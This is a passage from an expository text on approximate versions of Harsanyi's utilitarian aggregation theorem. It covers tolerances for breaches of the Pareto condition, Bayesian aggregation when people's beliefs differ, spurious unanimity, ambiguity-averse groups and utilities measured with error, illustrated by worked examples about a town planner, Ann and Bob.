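Nascimento suspects that the duality formula also holds without compactness and continuity. Theorem 3 already implies this if B is the least upper bound of the breaches instead of the largest breach. Setting ε = B gives an aggregator at distance at most B/2, and the easy half of the theorem shows that no aggregator is nearer.

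The bound does not grow with the number of prizes, because Nascimento's planner evaluates every mixture exactly and errs only in how the result depends on the individuals' utilities. The bound for nearly expected-utility preferences over lotteries does grow, since each further mixture could add an error.

### Three outcomes

Nascimento's Example 5 shows both a useful approximation and a worthless one. Suppose a town can build a playground, a pool or a library. Ann wants the playground, and Bob wants either of the other two. The planner's utility for the pool is α, which we first set to 0.8.

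| | Playground | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Nearest aggregator | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ann's and Bob's utilities always add up to 1, so one of them can gain only if the other loses. They agree about two lotteries only when the lotteries give the playground the same probability, and then they are both indifferent. The planner's worst breach of unanimity is between the pool and the library and has size 0.2.

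Every aggregator gives the pool and the library the same value, but the planner values them at 0.8 and 1. The best common value is 0.9, which differs from each by 0.1, so every aggregator is at least 0.1 from the planner's utility. The aggregator in the table, 0.9 times Bob's utility, is exactly 0.1 away.

When α is 0, a case that Nascimento takes from Weymark, the planner's utilities are 0, 0 and 1. The breach between the pool and the library is then 1, the whole length of the scale, so the nearest aggregator must be at least 0.5 away. But a constant utility of 0.5, which ignores both Ann and Bob, is also 0.5 away. The planner satisfies the relaxed conditions only if ε is at least 1, and at that tolerance every planner satisfies them.

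The constant is generally a useful benchmark. When α = 0.8, the constant is still 0.5 from the planner's utility, five times as far away as the best aggregator is, so the weighted sum explains most of what the planner does.

A planner can be well within the benchmark distance of an aggregator and still disagree with it substantially. For example, a planner who counts only the worse-off person assigns 1 if both Ann and Bob get bananas and 0 otherwise. This planner values a coin toss between two bananas and none at 0.5, and a coin toss that decides which of them gets a single banana at 0. The breach is 0.5, so the nearest aggregator is 0.25 away. A tolerance of 0.5 on a scale of length 1 therefore admits a planner who counts only the worse-off person.

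### Strictly positive weights

The theorems so far allow weights of zero, so the planner may ignore somebody. In the exact theory, Strong Pareto prevents this by making all weights strictly positive. Nascimento's relaxed version, ε-Strong Pareto, is ε-Semistrong Pareto plus the requirement that u₀(x) > u₀(y) − ε whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y and somebody strictly prefers x. Setting ε to 0 gives Strong Pareto.

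Example 6 shows that this does not guarantee a positive weight. The options are the points (x₁, x₂) of the quarter disc defined by x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The only individual has utility x₂, the planner has utility −x₁, and ε is 1.

The planner breaches by the full amount of 1 only when x is the corner (1, 0) and y has a first coordinate of 0. The individual's utility at that corner is 0, the lowest possible, so the individual cannot strictly prefer it to anything, and ε-Strong Pareto holds. But if the individual has a positive weight a, the residual −x₁ − ax₂ oscillates by √(1 + a²), which exceeds 1 even for small weights (it is 1.005 when a = 0.1).

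The problem comes from the curved edge of the disc. Let y be (0, 0), and move x from the corner along the edge until the individual's utility is 0.1. The breach falls from 1 to about 0.995, so an individual gain of 0.1 leaves a gap of only 0.005 between the breach and the tolerance. At a gain of 0.01, the gap is 0.00005. The gap shrinks with the square of the gain, so for any positive weight, the weighted gain exceeds the gap when the gain is small enough.

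Nascimento therefore introduces a sequential version of ε-Strong Pareto. It keeps ε-Semistrong Pareto and also rules out any sequence of pairs (xₖ, yₖ) in which some individual i always prefers xₖ and, in the limit, the following ratios are all at least zero:

- [u_j(xₖ) − u_j(yₖ)] / [u_i(xₖ) − u_i(yₖ)], for every other individual j
- [u₀(yₖ) − u₀(xₖ) − ε] / [u_i(xₖ) − u_i(yₖ)]

(The limit here is the limit inferior, which exists even if a ratio keeps fluctuating.) In such a sequence, any losses to other people, and any gap between the breach and ε, become negligible compared with i's gain. The points on the edge of the disc form such a sequence because the second ratio tends to zero.

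Theorem 5 states that the sequential condition holds exactly when u₀ lies within ε/2 of an aggregator whose weights are all strictly positive. Nascimento notes that refuting the condition typically takes infinitely many observations, so it is nearly impossible to test. Theorem 6 shows that ordinary ε-Strong Pareto is enough when there are finitely many prizes. The set of possible utility profiles then has flat faces instead of curved ones, so the gap cannot shrink faster than the gain.

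Even then, the guarantee may be of little use. In Example 7, the planner's utility is the same as Ann's. Ann's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0, −1 and −1. Ann and the planner are indifferent between the first and third outcomes, but Bob prefers the first, so the planner violates Strong Pareto. Yet ε-Strong Pareto holds for every positive ε, because the planner never breaches unanimity by a positive amount.

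With weights of 1 for Ann and ε for Bob, the residual has the values 0, ε and ε, so the approximation is within the permitted distance. Ann remains a dictator, and Bob's weight is only ε, which could be 0.001. The same method works whenever the individuals' utilities are bounded, because we can give a neglected person a weight small enough to use as little of the tolerance as we like. To ensure that Bob's interests count, we would need a minimum weight, and none of these conditions sets one.

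### How much a small tolerance guarantees

Whether a tolerance is strict or loose depends on the planner's oscillation, so it matters which options we include. For the planner with α = 0, only a trivial approximation existed. If we add a fourth outcome, a flood, with a utility of −99 for Ann, Bob and the planner, the worst breach is still 1 and the smallest distance still 0.5, but the planner's oscillation is now 100. When we rescale the planner's utility to run from 0 to 1, the breach is only 0.01, and an aggregator with weights of about 0.25 for Ann and 0.75 for Bob lies within 0.005. Yet the planner treats the three buildings exactly as before. The choice of options can thus make a planner look nearly utilitarian, so it is safer to set the scale by the options that the planner might really choose.

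The size of the group also matters, even though it does not appear in the bound. Suppose that a planner gives 980 people a weight of 0.001 each and another 20 people a weight of −0.001 each. Each person's utility ranges from 0 to 1 and can vary independently of the others'. The worst breach of unanimity occurs when the utilities of those 20 people rise from 0 to 1 and nobody else is affected, and its size is 0.02. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore allows the planner to give 20 people negative weights. In a society of a million, with weights of one millionth in magnitude, the same tolerance would allow negative weights for 20,000 people.

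A small distance between an aggregator and the planner's utility also does not determine the weights. Let r be the largest difference in Ann's utility between two options that leave everyone else indifferent. If two aggregators both lie within δ of the planner's utility, they differ by at most 2δ at any option. The differences they assign between Ann's two options therefore differ by at most 4δ, so the weights they give her differ by at most 4δ/r. With δ = 0.01 and r = 1, the bound is 0.04, which is fairly precise for a group of two but is 40 times the average weight in a group of 1,000.

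In the town's decision, r is zero, because every change that affects Ann also affects Bob. Weights of 5 for Ann and 5.9 for Bob, with a constant of −5, produce the same aggregator as weights of 0 and 0.9 with no constant. The weights can also fail to be unique in the exact theorem. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state that they are unique only if the utilities are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. In one of their examples, a third person's utility u_C is twice the sum of the other two. A planner with utility 2u_A + 2u_B satisfies Strong Pareto, but the same utility equals 4u_A + 4u_B − u_C, which gives the third person a negative weight.

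The weights need not be equal either, although classical utilitarianism counts everyone equally. We can always make positive weights equal by changing the units of the individuals' utilities, but Mongin objects that the axioms don't justify this. Mongin instead considers a rule that determines the planner's preference from any possible list of individual utilities. Under Pareto Indifference, expected utility and a version of IIA, the same weights apply to all lists. They are equal if exchanging people's utilities never changes the planner's preference. Nascimento's theorem concerns a single list, so a planner could be nearly utilitarian for every list and still use different weights for each. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism.

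All of the theorems assume that everyone, including the planner, satisfies expected utility exactly. We can relax this for the planner. Suppose that u₀ is not affine but lies within δ of an affine utility ℓ. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then

ℓ(x) ≥ u₀(x) − δ ≥ u₀(y) − ε − δ ≥ ℓ(y) − ε − 2δ.

By Theorem 3, ℓ lies within ε/2 + δ of an aggregator, so u₀ lies within ε/2 + 2δ of it. The bound on δ grows with the number of prizes, so that number matters again when the planner's evaluation of mixtures is inexact. For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.02 for both unanimity and the reduction of compound lotteries, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three prizes, δ is at most 0.02, so the planner is within 0.05 of an aggregator. With 1,000 prizes, the halving bound allows δ to be as large as 0.2, and the guarantee weakens to 0.41.

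Nascimento also points to a 2020 result by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas that allows violations of both independence and the Pareto condition. Under smoothness assumptions, the social preference still resembles a utilitarian one for small changes. Errors in the individuals' utilities are a separate problem because their effect depends on the weights. Differences in beliefs are also a separate problem. Nascimento expects a similar theorem to hold for infinitely many individuals under additional assumptions, but the existing proof does not cover that case.

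### What the weighted sum measures

Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi, that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare, applies here too, because the approximate theorem uses the same utilities. Suppose that we can measure Ann's and Bob's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of each is the square root of their welfare. Each is then indifferent between a welfare of 0.25 for sure and a coin toss between 1 and 0. A planner who adds up their utilities prefers a welfare of 0.36 for each (total utility 1.2) to 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob (total utility 1), even though total welfare is only 0.72 in the first case and 1 in the second.

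Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal while Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. The axioms concern only the order in which a person ranks lotteries. Other utility numbers can represent the same order, and with them the planner's formula is no longer a simple sum.

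The relaxed Pareto condition is no more vulnerable to this criticism than the exact one. The exact condition involves only preferences, while the relaxed one limits the size of a utility difference. But the test with the 50/51 lotteries states this limit as a preference between lotteries, so the limit does not presuppose that utility measures welfare or strength of preference.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer the objection by defining utilitarianism independently of risk. They start with an observer who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of individual welfare, as Bentham would. They assume that each person's welfare ranks the sure outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences, though the spacing of the numbers may differ. They then assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying both expected utility and Pareto Indifference.

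These assumptions force welfare and utility to agree in spacing as well as in order. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For sure outcomes it must also rise with total welfare. If z₁, …, zₙ are the individuals' welfare levels, this means that

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ),

where f gives the observer's utility for each total, and each f_i gives an individual's utility multiplied by its weight. If welfare levels can vary independently and the functions are continuous, the only solutions are straight lines with a common slope. Each person's welfare is therefore an affine function of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It follows that every planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

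The square-root example violates these assumptions. Total welfare is 1 whether one person has all of it or each has 0.5, but with equal weights the sum of the square roots is 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second, so it is not a function of the total. Unequal weights do not help, because a function of the total must have the same value whether Ann or Bob has everything.

This argument also has an approximate version. Suppose the observer breaches Pareto Indifference by at most ε, so the two sides of the equation differ by at most ε/2. Raising Ann's welfare by some amount gives the same total as raising Bob's by that amount instead, so the resulting changes in f₁ and f₂ differ by at most ε. Two equal steps at different points on Ann's welfare scale can each be compared with the same step on Bob's, so the two changes in f₁ differ by at most 2ε. Equal gains in welfare therefore correspond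 to nearly equal gains in weighted utility.

Conversely, if welfare and utility are far apart, a planner who maximises welfare must breach unanimity by a large amount. In the square-root example, a planner who is utilitarian about welfare maximises the expected average welfare of Ann and Bob. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between a sure welfare of 0.25 for both and a coin toss that gives both 1 or both 0. The planner values the sure option at 0.25 and the coin toss at 0.5. The breach is 0.25 on a scale of length 1, so the planner's valuation is at least 0.125 from every weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

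The approximate version of the theorem therefore leaves open what the sum measures. If we accept Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumptions approximately, we can interpret it as approximately a weighted sum of welfare. But anyone who thinks a planner should promote welfare even against people's unanimous attitudes to risk has no reason to want ε to be small.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, pursues this last doubt by combining Harsanyi's theorem with a similar one for utilities that measure the intensity of an improvement. If every combination of individual satisfaction levels is possible, and at least two people are not indifferent among all outcomes, the two kinds of utility must coincide. Hosoya finds this conclusion suspiciously strong and attributes it to Pareto Indifference. When a lottery affects only Ann, that condition makes the planner adopt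 her exact attitude to risk, although someone acting for society might reasonably be more cautious.

The relaxed condition allows some such caution. If Ann is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana, a planner with a tolerance of 0.02 may value the strawberry up to 0.02 more. If a banana for Ann is worth 0.4 to the planner, the extra 0.02 is equivalent to raising her chance of a banana by five percentage points. If a banana for her is worth only 0.001, as it might be in a society of 1,000, the tolerance does not limit how cautious the planner may be on her behalf.

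## Where a small disagreement in beliefs breaks Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, whose probabilities everyone knows. Most collective decisions depend on events such as floods or wars, and people disagree about how likely these are. If people differ even slightly in both beliefs and tastes, a planner who maximises expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only by copying one person's utility and probabilities. But when the disagreement is small, a planner who averages everyone's utility violates unanimity only slightly.

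### Why the planner must copy one person

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.53 and Bob thinks it is 0.47. Each values a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0, and does not care what the other gets. An act specifies what each person receives if it rains and if it does not, and Ann and Bob each value an act at its expected utility under their own probabilities.

We can mix acts as we mix lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem still applies to these valuations. If the planner is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are, the planner's valuation must be a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, a banana for Ann if it rains is worth 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.265 to the planner, and a banana for Bob if it rains is worth 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.235. For a banana given if it stays dry, the two values are swapped. The planner therefore favours Ann in the rain and Bob in dry weather.

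A planner who maximises expected utility cannot do this. They multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of the weather, so the ratio between the value of Ann's banana and the value of Bob's must be the same in both kinds of weather, but no pair of positive weights makes the two ratios equal. The planner can only give one person no weight and adopt the other person's utility and probability of rain. The same would be true if Ann's probability were 0.501 and Bob's 0.499.

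Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish published the result for two people in 1989, and Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved impossibility theorems for larger groups. A later version, in Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, lets outcomes be lotteries and uses two conditions on how people differ:

- The utilities are affinely independent. This means that for each individual there is a pair of lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. The planner must then have the probabilities of one of the individuals.
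- The probabilities are linearly independent, so that no individual's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. The planner must then have the utility of one of the individuals, up to zero and unit. If the planner respects only unanimous indifference, it may be the negative of that utility.

If both conditions hold, one individual dictates both the planner's tastes and the planner's beliefs.

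To see why, take two acts that give x and y in state s and are identical in every other state. Since the planner's valuation is a weighted sum of the individuals' valuations,

p₀(s)[u₀(x) − u₀(y)] = Σ aᵢpᵢ(s)[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)].

Summing over all states gives u₀(x) − u₀(y) = Σ aᵢ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]. If we multiply this by p₀(s) and subtract it from the first equation, we get

Σ aᵢ[pᵢ(s) − p₀(s)][uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] = 0.

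When the utilities are affinely independent, we can choose x and y so that only Ann's term remains. Then either her weight is zero or her probability of s equals the planner's, and the same goes for everyone else. When the probabilities are linearly independent, we can instead use the first equation, which expresses p₀ as a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. Only one set of coefficients gives p₀, so the coefficients are the same for every pair x and y that the planner does not find equally good. Everyone with a nonzero weight therefore has the planner's utility up to sign and scale.

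Neither condition depends on the size of the disagreement, but both require enough variety, since linear independence needs at least as many states as people. Strong Pareto rules out even a dictatorship, because Ann and Bob would both need positive weights. Both would then have to share the planner's probabilities, which is impossible when theirs differ.

One can avoid the problem by letting the planner's utility for an outcome depend on the weather. The planner may then favour Ann in the rain, which makes the weighted sum acceptable. Mongin objects that the planner's preferences would no longer determine any probabilities, because rescaling the utilities could offset a change in the probability of rain. Adding enough structure to identify the probabilities brings back similar impossibility results, though these need stronger assumptions about diversity. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent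 Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reached a similar conclusion for two people.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue that a planner should not respect a unanimous preference when people hold it for incompatible reasons. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight.

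Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they do not fight. A planner who gives them equal weight would therefore oppose the duel, whatever the planner believed about their chances. The men agree to fight only because each wants to win and thinks he is likely to, so their opposing beliefs offset their opposing preferences. Gilboa and colleagues follow Mongin in calling this spurious unanimity.

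Their remedy restricts the Pareto condition to acts that depend only on events to which all individuals assign the same probabilities. The planner must be indifferent between two such acts if every individual is. The restricted condition does not apply to the duel, because the men disagree about the probability that the first will win.

Gilboa and colleagues assume that everyone's probabilities allow events to be divided into ever less likely parts. They prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so the planner may count everyone's interests equally while giving more weight to a meteorologist's forecast. The weights on probabilities add up to 1, but further conditions are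 needed to ensure that none are negative.

A condition on agreed events also constrains the planner's beliefs about disputed ones. The proof starts with an event to which every individual gives probability ½. Swapping the two prizes in a bet on this event leaves every individual indifferent, so the planner must be indifferent too, and must therefore give the event probability ½. Each event has a list of the probabilities that the individuals and the planner give it. These lists form a convex set, so the planner's probability of any event depends only on the individuals' probabilities of it. The dependence is linear, for the same geometric reason as in Harsanyi's theorem.

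The restricted condition has its own problem. Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* calls it complementary ignorance, following earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers, with probability 3/7 for the left, 3/7 for the middle and 1/7 for the right. Ann finds the middle drawer empty, and Bob finds the left one empty. Each now thinks there is a 75% chance that the key is not in the right drawer. Because they agree, the restricted condition requires the planner to value a bet on this like a 75% chance of the same prize. But their observations together show that the key must be in the right drawer. The planner could work this out from knowing that Ann gives the middle drawer probability 0 and Bob gives the left drawer probability 0.

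Pivato and Tchouante also object to fixed weighted averages of probabilities because such averages fit poorly with Bayesian updating. Suppose Ann gives A a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.5, and evidence arrives that is four times as likely if A is true. With equal weights, the planner gets 0.903 by averaging their probabilities and then updating, but 0.886 if Ann and Bob update before the planner averages.

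### How large the breach is

The impossibility theorems show that a planner who averages different people's utilities must sometimes breach unanimity. We can calculate a limit on the size of the breach, though the theorems do not show how large it is.

Suppose that each individual's utility runs from 0 to 1 and that the planner's utility is a weighted average of the individuals' utilities, with nonnegative weights. Suppose also that each individual's probability of every event is within η of the planner's. Then for any quantity between 0 and 1, the planner's expected value and each individual's differ by at most η, because the quantity is an average of bets that pay either 0 or 1, and the two expected values of each bet differ by at most η.

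The planner's expectation of Ann's utility is therefore within η of Ann's own, and the same is true for everyone else. If U₀ is the planner's valuation of an act and Uᵢ is individual i's, then U₀ is within η of Σ aᵢUᵢ. Any planner within η of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights breaches unanimity by at most 2η. If η = 0.03, the breach is at most 0.06, regardless of the number of people, states or outcomes.

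Ann and Bob come close to this limit. Suppose the planner gives them equal weight and thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. Act g gives Ann a banana if it is dry and Bob one if it rains, so each values it at 0.47 and the planner values it at 0.5. Act f gives Ann an 88.7% chance of a banana if it rains and Bob the same chance if it is dry. Each values f at 0.53 × 0.887 = 0.47, but the planner values it at only 0.443. The planner prefers g by 0.057, although Ann and Bob are indifferent. This is the planner's worst breach, so by Nascimento's duality formula the nearest weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's valuations, plus a constant, is about 0.028 away from the planner's valuation.

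If Ann's probability were 0.501 and Bob's 0.499, the equal-weight planner's worst breach of the Pareto condition would be only 0.002, but the exact condition would still allow only dictators. If both probabilities were exactly 0.5, it would allow every weighting. The set of exact solutions therefore changes abruptly when the probabilities become equal, even though the equal-weight planner's breach shrinks smoothly to zero. A counterexample to the exact theorem can thus prove that its conclusion fails without proving that it fails by much.

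The limit requires beliefs to be close on every event, not just on every state. Suppose there are 100 states and the planner gives each a probability of 0.01. If Ann gives each of the first 50 a probability of 0.0106 and each of the rest 0.0094, she is within 0.0006 of the planner on every state, but 0.03 away on the event that one of the first 50 occurs. A few people with eccentric beliefs have little effect in a large group. If individual i's beliefs are within ηᵢ of the planner's, the same argument limits the breach to 2Σ aᵢηᵢ, so someone with a weight of 0.001 adds at most 0.002.

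The breach is also large on the planner's own scale. If the duellists' utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each man's utility for no duel is 5/6. An equal-weight planner then values the duel at 1/2 and no duel at 5/6, so the breach is 1/3. This is the whole range of the planner's utility over these outcomes, so a tolerance this large excludes nothing. But the men must also disagree extremely, because each will prefer the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their probabilities that the first man will win must therefore differ by more than 2/3.

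### Averaging tastes and beliefs

Even a large disagreement about probabilities causes little trouble if tastes are close. Nascimento gives an example with three prizes and three states, in which the tastes depend on ε. For ε = 0.04, the figures are as follows.

| | Utilities of the three prizes | Probabilities of the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.06, 0.01, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bob | 0.04, −0.01, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |

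Both independence conditions hold, so the exact theorem requires a dictator over both tastes and beliefs. Nascimento instead considers a planner who averages Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. This planner never breaches unanimity, but does not quite maximise expected utility. The planner's valuation is within ε/2 = 0.02 of an expected utility that uses Ann's tastes and the average of the two people's probabilities. Ann's tastes still prevail in this approximation, but nobody dictates the beliefs. (Replacing Bob's tastes with Ann's changes only Bob's half of the average, so the actual error is at most 0.01.)

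Averaging the tastes as well reduces the error further. Suppose the planner uses the same weights aᵢ for tastes and probabilities, and write E₀ and Eᵢ for expected values under the planner's probabilities and individual i's. Then

U₀(f) − Σ aᵢUᵢ(f) = Σ aᵢ(E₀ − Eᵢ)[uᵢ(f) − u₀(f)].

Subtracting u₀ on the right-hand side doesn't change its value, because the differences between the individuals' probabilities and the planner's average to zero. If beliefs are within η of the planner's and each uᵢ − u₀ oscillates by at most τ, the right-hand side is at most ητ in size, and the breach is at most 2ητ. In the example, η is 0.125 and τ is 0.01, so a planner who averages both beliefs and utilities breaches unanimity by at most 0.0025. A large breach therefore requires substantial disagreement about both beliefs and tastes.

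If both disagreements are large, one can relax the restricted Pareto condition instead of the full one. Nascimento's Proposition 2 does this with a separate tolerance for tastes and for beliefs:

- For lotteries with agreed probabilities, the planner may breach unanimity by at most ε₁.
- If every individual thinks an event E at least as likely as an event F on whose probability everyone agrees, including the planner, then the planner's probability of E may be at most ε₂/2 below that of F.

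Nascimento assumes that probabilities are divisible, as Gilboa and colleagues do, and that everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way. The two conditions then hold exactly when the planner's utility is within ε₁/2 of a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant, and the planner's probabilities differ from some weighted average of the individuals' probabilities by at most ε₂ in total, as with the pooled forecasts. All weights are nonnegative, and the weights on utilities can again differ from those on probabilities. A planner can meet both conditions and still reject the duel.

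Pivato and Tchouante separate the two problems completely by using what Machina called almost-objective uncertainty, an idea that goes back to Poincaré. Suppose the state is the fraction s of the day that has passed when rain begins. Ann expects rain late in the day, with probability density 2s, and Bob expects it early, with density 2(1−s). The table shows the probability each assigns to a given decimal digit of s being 5 or more.

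| Digit | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Third | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

Anyone whose probabilities have a continuous density will give a probability close to 0.5 for a late enough digit. For a planner who considers all times equally likely, η on bets about these three digits is 0.25, 0.025 and 0.0025, so the 2η limit falls from 0.5 to 0.05 to 0.005.

Pivato and Tchouante's Pareto condition applies only in the limit. If every individual comes to prefer one sequence of such bets to another as the bets depend on later and later digits, the planner must not come to have the opposite preference. Suppose there are two lotteries such that everyone strictly prefers the first to the second. Then, under technical conditions, the Pareto condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with nonnegative weights,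 plus a constant. The condition does not restrict the planner's beliefs, because differences in belief do not affect the value of the bets in the limit.

A second condition, on beliefs, requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences between acts that have the same two possible outcomes, provided that everyone ranks these outcomes the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility and probabilities are divisible, this condition holds exactly when the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals'. Pivato and Tchouante see having two conditions as an advantage, because how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and what to believe is not. The second condition can apply to the bet on the key, so it does not avoid the problem of complementary ignorance, but a planner can adopt the first condition without it.

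### Groups with ambiguity-averse members

So far, each person has had a single probability for every event. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007) show in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* that aggregation can fail when some people are averse to ambiguity, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities. An example of such a person is the maxmin bettor, who values each act at its lowest expected value over that range.

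Suppose Ann and Bob both believe only that the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. An act gives Ann a banana if it rains and Bob a banana if it does not. Each judges the act by their own worst case, so each values it at 0.4. A planner who weights them equally sees that exactly one of them will get a banana whether or not it rains, so the planner values the act at 0.5, without ambiguity. A lottery that gives each of them a 40% chance of a banana is worth 0.4 to Ann, to Bob and to the planner. The planner therefore prefers the act to the lottery by 0.1, although Ann and Bob are indifferent between them.

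Gajdos and colleagues' theorem covers maxmin preferences and many others. It assumes that tastes are diverse enough that, for each individual, there is a pair of acts between which only that individual has a preference. It also assumes that everyone, including the planner, satisfies independence when they mix acts with certain simple acts, such as those that give the same lottery in every state. If the planner respects unanimous strict preferences, the planner's valuation must be a weighted sum of the individuals', and two people can both have positive weight only if they are both neutral toward ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse member therefore either is a dictator or has no weight. Restricting the Pareto condition to people with identical beliefs does not avoid this result, because Ann and Bob already have identical beliefs.

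The planner could add up Ann's and Bob's valuations, but would then value the act at 0.4 even though its outcome is worth 0.5 in either weather. Gajdos and colleagues show that aggregation becomes possible if one accepts such violations, which means giving up state-by-state comparisons. It is also possible if everyone has the same preferences over lotteries and people differ only in how they bet on uncertain events.

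Gajdos and colleagues do not give an approximate version of their theorem, nor does Nascimento, nor do Pivato and Tchouante. Pivato and Tchouante's theorem about late digits covers ambiguity-averse individuals, but only because the ambiguity disappears in the limit. The 2η calculation gives a partial answer for ordinary acts. Suppose that every probability an individual considers possible is within η of the planner's single probability, for every event. Under maxmin and the other preferences that Pivato and Tchouante cover, the individual's valuation of an act lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over those probabilities. The valuation is therefore still within η of the planner's expectation of that individual's utility, and the breach is still at most 2η.

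The planner can be ambiguity-averse too. Suppose that the planner and all the individuals have maxmin preferences with the same range of probabilities, and that the range includes a central probability distribution within η of all the others. The planner's valuation V₀ is at least the average of the individuals' valuations, because each individual may have a different worst case but the planner uses one worst case for everybody. It also exceeds that average by at most η, because V₀ is no higher than the expected value under the central distribution, while each individual's valuation is at most η below it. If everyone finds f at least as good as g, then

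V₀(f) ≥ Σ aᵢVᵢ(f) ≥ Σ aᵢVᵢ(g) ≥ V₀(g) − η.

The breach is at most 0.1 when the range is 0.4 to 0.6, as in the example, and at most 0.01 when it is 0.49 to 0.51. With a range this narrow, an agent with maxmin preferences represents the group quite well, although Gajdos and colleagues conclude that such a representative agent makes little sense. When the range is wide, the failure is as serious as they suggest. In their own example, two people with opposite tastes consider every probability possible, so each values a similar act at 0, while a maxmin planner who weighs them equally values it at 0.5.

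## Aggregating preferences that are incomplete or known only within an error

Harsanyi's theorem still holds under small errors in people's utilities if everyone agrees on some comparison by a margin much larger than the errors. Without such a comparison, a tiny error can make a planner who ignores unanimity look exactly utilitarian. The errors may come from measurement, or from people who slightly violate independence, so that no expected utility fits their preferences exactly.

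### Ties and small gaps

In the town's choice between a playground, a pool and a library, Ann's utilities were 1, 0 and 0, Bob's were 0, 1 and 1, and one planner's were 0, 0 and 1. Because Ann and Bob were both indifferent between the pool and the library, no weighted sum of their utilities came closer to this planner's utility than a constant did.

Now suppose Ann really values the library at 0.01. The planner's utility is then exactly 100u_A + 100u_B − 100, a weighted sum with equal positive weights. If a survey measures utilities only to within 0.01, its results fit both cases.

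When each utility may be off by up to δ, the difference between two utilities may be off by up to 2δ. We can therefore be sure that Ann finds x at least as good as y only if her measured utility for x is at least 2δ higher. We can almost never be sure that she is indifferent, because even if her measured utilities are equal, she may prefer either option by up to 2δ. The exception is when two options tie whatever the utilities are. In the coin tosses with apples and strawberries, Ann and Bob each faced the same chances in both tosses, so they were indifferent however much they liked either fruit.

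### A condition with thresholds

Nascimento ends with a condition that suits this problem. The planner must follow a unanimous preference only if it is strong enough:

u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) whenever uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) + εᵢ for every individual i.

With finitely many outcomes, there are then nonnegative weights for which the residual u₀ − Σ aᵢuᵢ oscillates by at most Σ aᵢεᵢ.

We can combine these thresholds with the planner's own tolerance. Suppose that each individual's actual utility uᵢ is within δᵢ of an affine utility ℓᵢ, that the planner's utility u₀ is within δ₀ of an affine ℓ₀, and that the planner breaches unanimity by at most ε. If ℓᵢ(x) ≥ ℓᵢ(y) + 2δᵢ for every individual, then everyone really does find x at least as good as y, since

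uᵢ(x) ≥ ℓᵢ(x) − δᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ(y) + δᵢ ≥ uᵢ(y).

The planner's utility for x is therefore at most ε below that for y, and ℓ₀(x) is at most ε + 2δ₀ below ℓ₀(y).

The next step is to find the pair (x, y) that makes ℓ₀(x) − ℓ₀(y) as low as possible, among all pairs that clear the thresholds. With finitely many outcomes, this is a linear programme, a problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If at least one pair clears the thresholds, linear duality gives each constraint a price aᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for all lotteries x and y,

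ℓ₀(x) − ℓ₀(y) ≥ Σ aᵢ[ℓᵢ(x) − ℓᵢ(y) − 2δᵢ] − ε − 2δ₀.

The prices serve as the weights. Rearranging shows that the residual ℓ₀ − Σ aᵢℓᵢ oscillates by at most

ε + 2δ₀ + 2Σ aᵢδᵢ.

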